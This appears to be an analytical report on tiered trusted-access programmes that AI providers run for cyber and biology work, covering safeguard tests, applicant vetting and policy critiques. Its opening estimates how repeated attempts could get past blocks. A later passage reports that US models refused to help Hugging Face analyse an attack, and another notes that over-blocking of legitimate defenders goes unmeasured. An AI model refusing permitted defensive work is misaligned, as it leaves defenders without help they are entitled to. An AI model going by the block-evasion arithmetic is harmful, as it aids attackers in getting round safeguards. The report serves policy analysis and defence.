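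Under Defense Access, the model completed the operation in all four trials in which the safeguards did not intervene. An attacker with this access could keep trying after being blocked. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 57% chance of at least one success. The real figure could be much lower, because all four successes may have come from one easy challenge. Blocked attempts would also leave a record, and monitoring should flag an account that is repeatedly blocked while attempting multi-stage attacks. The tier is much safer if someone reviews those flags than if it relies on the blocks alone.

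The test did not measure how often Defense Access interrupts legitimate defensive work, because every challenge involved an attack. A tier that blocked every request would have scored even better. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still be blocked from doing work their tier permits. The challenges were also fixed, so they reveal little about how well the safeguards would work against skilled attackers who rewrite their prompts.

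Anthropic said the results gave it confidence that it could share advanced cyber abilities safely with more defenders. That conclusion also depends on which organisations it admits. In the test, Anthropic assigned the settings itself and no applicant took part, so the table does not measure how often reviewers approve fronts for criminals or turn away honest small firms.

To test its admission process, Anthropic could hire people to apply with invented companies, borrowed credentials and stolen documents, without telling its reviewers, and count how many are admitted. It could also have independent experts re-examine a sample of rejected applications. Anthropic could then use both sets of results to estimate how often malicious and legitimate applicants are admitted.

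### Why biology is harder

A penetration tester needs permission from the owner of the target system, who can give it in writing. Biology has no close equivalent. A university may approve a project on a virus, but nobody owns the virus the way a bank owns its network, and a scientist can apply what they learn far beyond the approved project. A biosafety certificate mainly shows that a laboratory can handle a pathogen without accidents.

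Security researchers can also point to public credits for flaws they have reported, which show that they have used dangerous knowledge responsibly before. A biologist's publications, by contrast, show expertise, which is what makes a malicious biologist dangerous. Monitoring also reveals less about misuse in biology, because laboratory work happens where the provider cannot see it, whereas people attacking a computer network often use the model at each step.

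OpenAI announced a special access programme for life-science research in its 2025 system card for GPT-5. It planned to consider each applicant's intended use, governance and security controls. Approved organisations would get detailed help with biodefence and other research, but OpenAI would still suppress answers that could enable someone to make a weapon. In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, published a framework for a similar approach called managed access.

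Anthropic approves users for cyber and biology work separately, because verifying someone's record of finding software flaws does not establish a legitimate need for pathogen research. Approval for cyber work at any tier leaves the biology safeguards unchanged, so a power company's security team does not gain help with virology. Scientists have to apply through a separate life-sciences programme. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the company's strongest model for both fields as available only to vetted organisations.

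### Who should be admitted

In July 2026, an autonomous agent built with OpenAI's technology broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The company tried to use leading US models to analyse data from the attack, but they refused because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that the company turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue then argued that all defenders, "not just a few selected ones", need powerful models without restrictions.

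OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the attack. The company will therefore have access if it is attacked again, but the case shows a weakness of any programme that people must join in advance. Defenders may not know that they need looser safeguards until somebody is already inside their network, and even Anthropic's two-day target would then be slow. A prominent victim can probably get a provider's attention faster than a small school or clinic can. Providers could reduce this problem with an emergency route for organisations under attack, though criminals would try to pose as victims to use it.

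Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, goes further and argues that closed models should offer advanced cyber abilities widely, with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response to misuse. He reasons that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software with AI before releasing it, while attackers can use open-weight models only a few months behind the best closed ones and remove their safety training. His proposal would keep usage monitoring but rely much less on user verification.

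Saxe also expects attackers to avoid relying heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams will watch and block them. But the attackers behind the 832 banned accounts and the Chinese espionage campaign all used Claude, which is closed and monitored. He could still be right about defenders, who might gain more from wide access than these attackers would. However, a policy that relies on monitoring has to catch misuse early, and Anthropic did not do so in the espionage case.

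The vulnerabilities found through Glasswing are the best evidence that access helps defenders. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that more than 33,000 of these have been rated critical or high severity, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times greater.

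Those counts come from 33 survey reports in which organisations classified their findings differently, and fewer than half gave the number of flaws they had fixed. The number fixed matters because, as OpenAI wrote in June, a vulnerability report protects nobody until someone acts on it. The figures also support both sides of the dispute. A small group of vetted organisations evidently found many flaws, which suggests that narrow access can provide much of the benefit. But the organisations left out presumably have flaws that nobody has looked for with the same tools.

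OpenAI has argued that defensive abilities should not be concentrated in a few hands, while Anthropic began with a short list of partners. The companies have moved closer together. Anthropic now accepts individuals at its lowest tier, and OpenAI limits its strongest cyber model to organisations that have received two approvals. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's claim that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. It also reports complaints from researchers that Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

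Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, accepts that US safeguards have given competitors an opening but opposes simply removing them. He told CNA that providers should replace uniform refusals with "controlled capability allocation", which is essentially graded access. The compromise is sensible in principle, but it gives providers a new kind of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that access to models is now a source of competitive advantage in security, alongside talent, data and infrastructure, and that AI companies help decide who gets that access.

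For offensive work, critics are largely right that these schemes favour large, well-documented organisations. A big company already has audit certificates, managed devices and staff who can complete the forms. A freelance penetration tester may be just as skilled and have written permission from every client, but cannot apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier or OpenAI's Daybreak Red. OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals, but offers no way to request one.

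The charge is weaker for defensive work. Independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply for both companies' lower tiers, and a small testing firm can reach Anthropic's Red Team tier without an expensive accreditation. OpenAI says that no contract or purchase guarantees approval, although individuals need a paid plan to apply. The remaining bias is understandable, because a reviewer can check a public registry in minutes but may need days to judge an unknown person's work. Reviewers who must decide quickly will therefore tend to favour applicants with formal paperwork.

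Providers could correct some of this by letting established researchers vouch for newcomers, or by giving a freelancer access to one client's systems for the length of a contract. Both would take more staff time per applicant, and a criminal could try to exploit either.

The top tier, Specialized Access, poses a harder problem for applicants outside the United States. It has the fewest restrictions, and Anthropic reviews every application for it in collaboration with the US government. A European or Asian grid operator that wants this access to test its own defences must therefore go through a review that involves a foreign government. The US government may have good reasons to be involved, given how the models can be used against a power grid, but the operator's own government, which is responsible for that grid, has no stated role in the decision.
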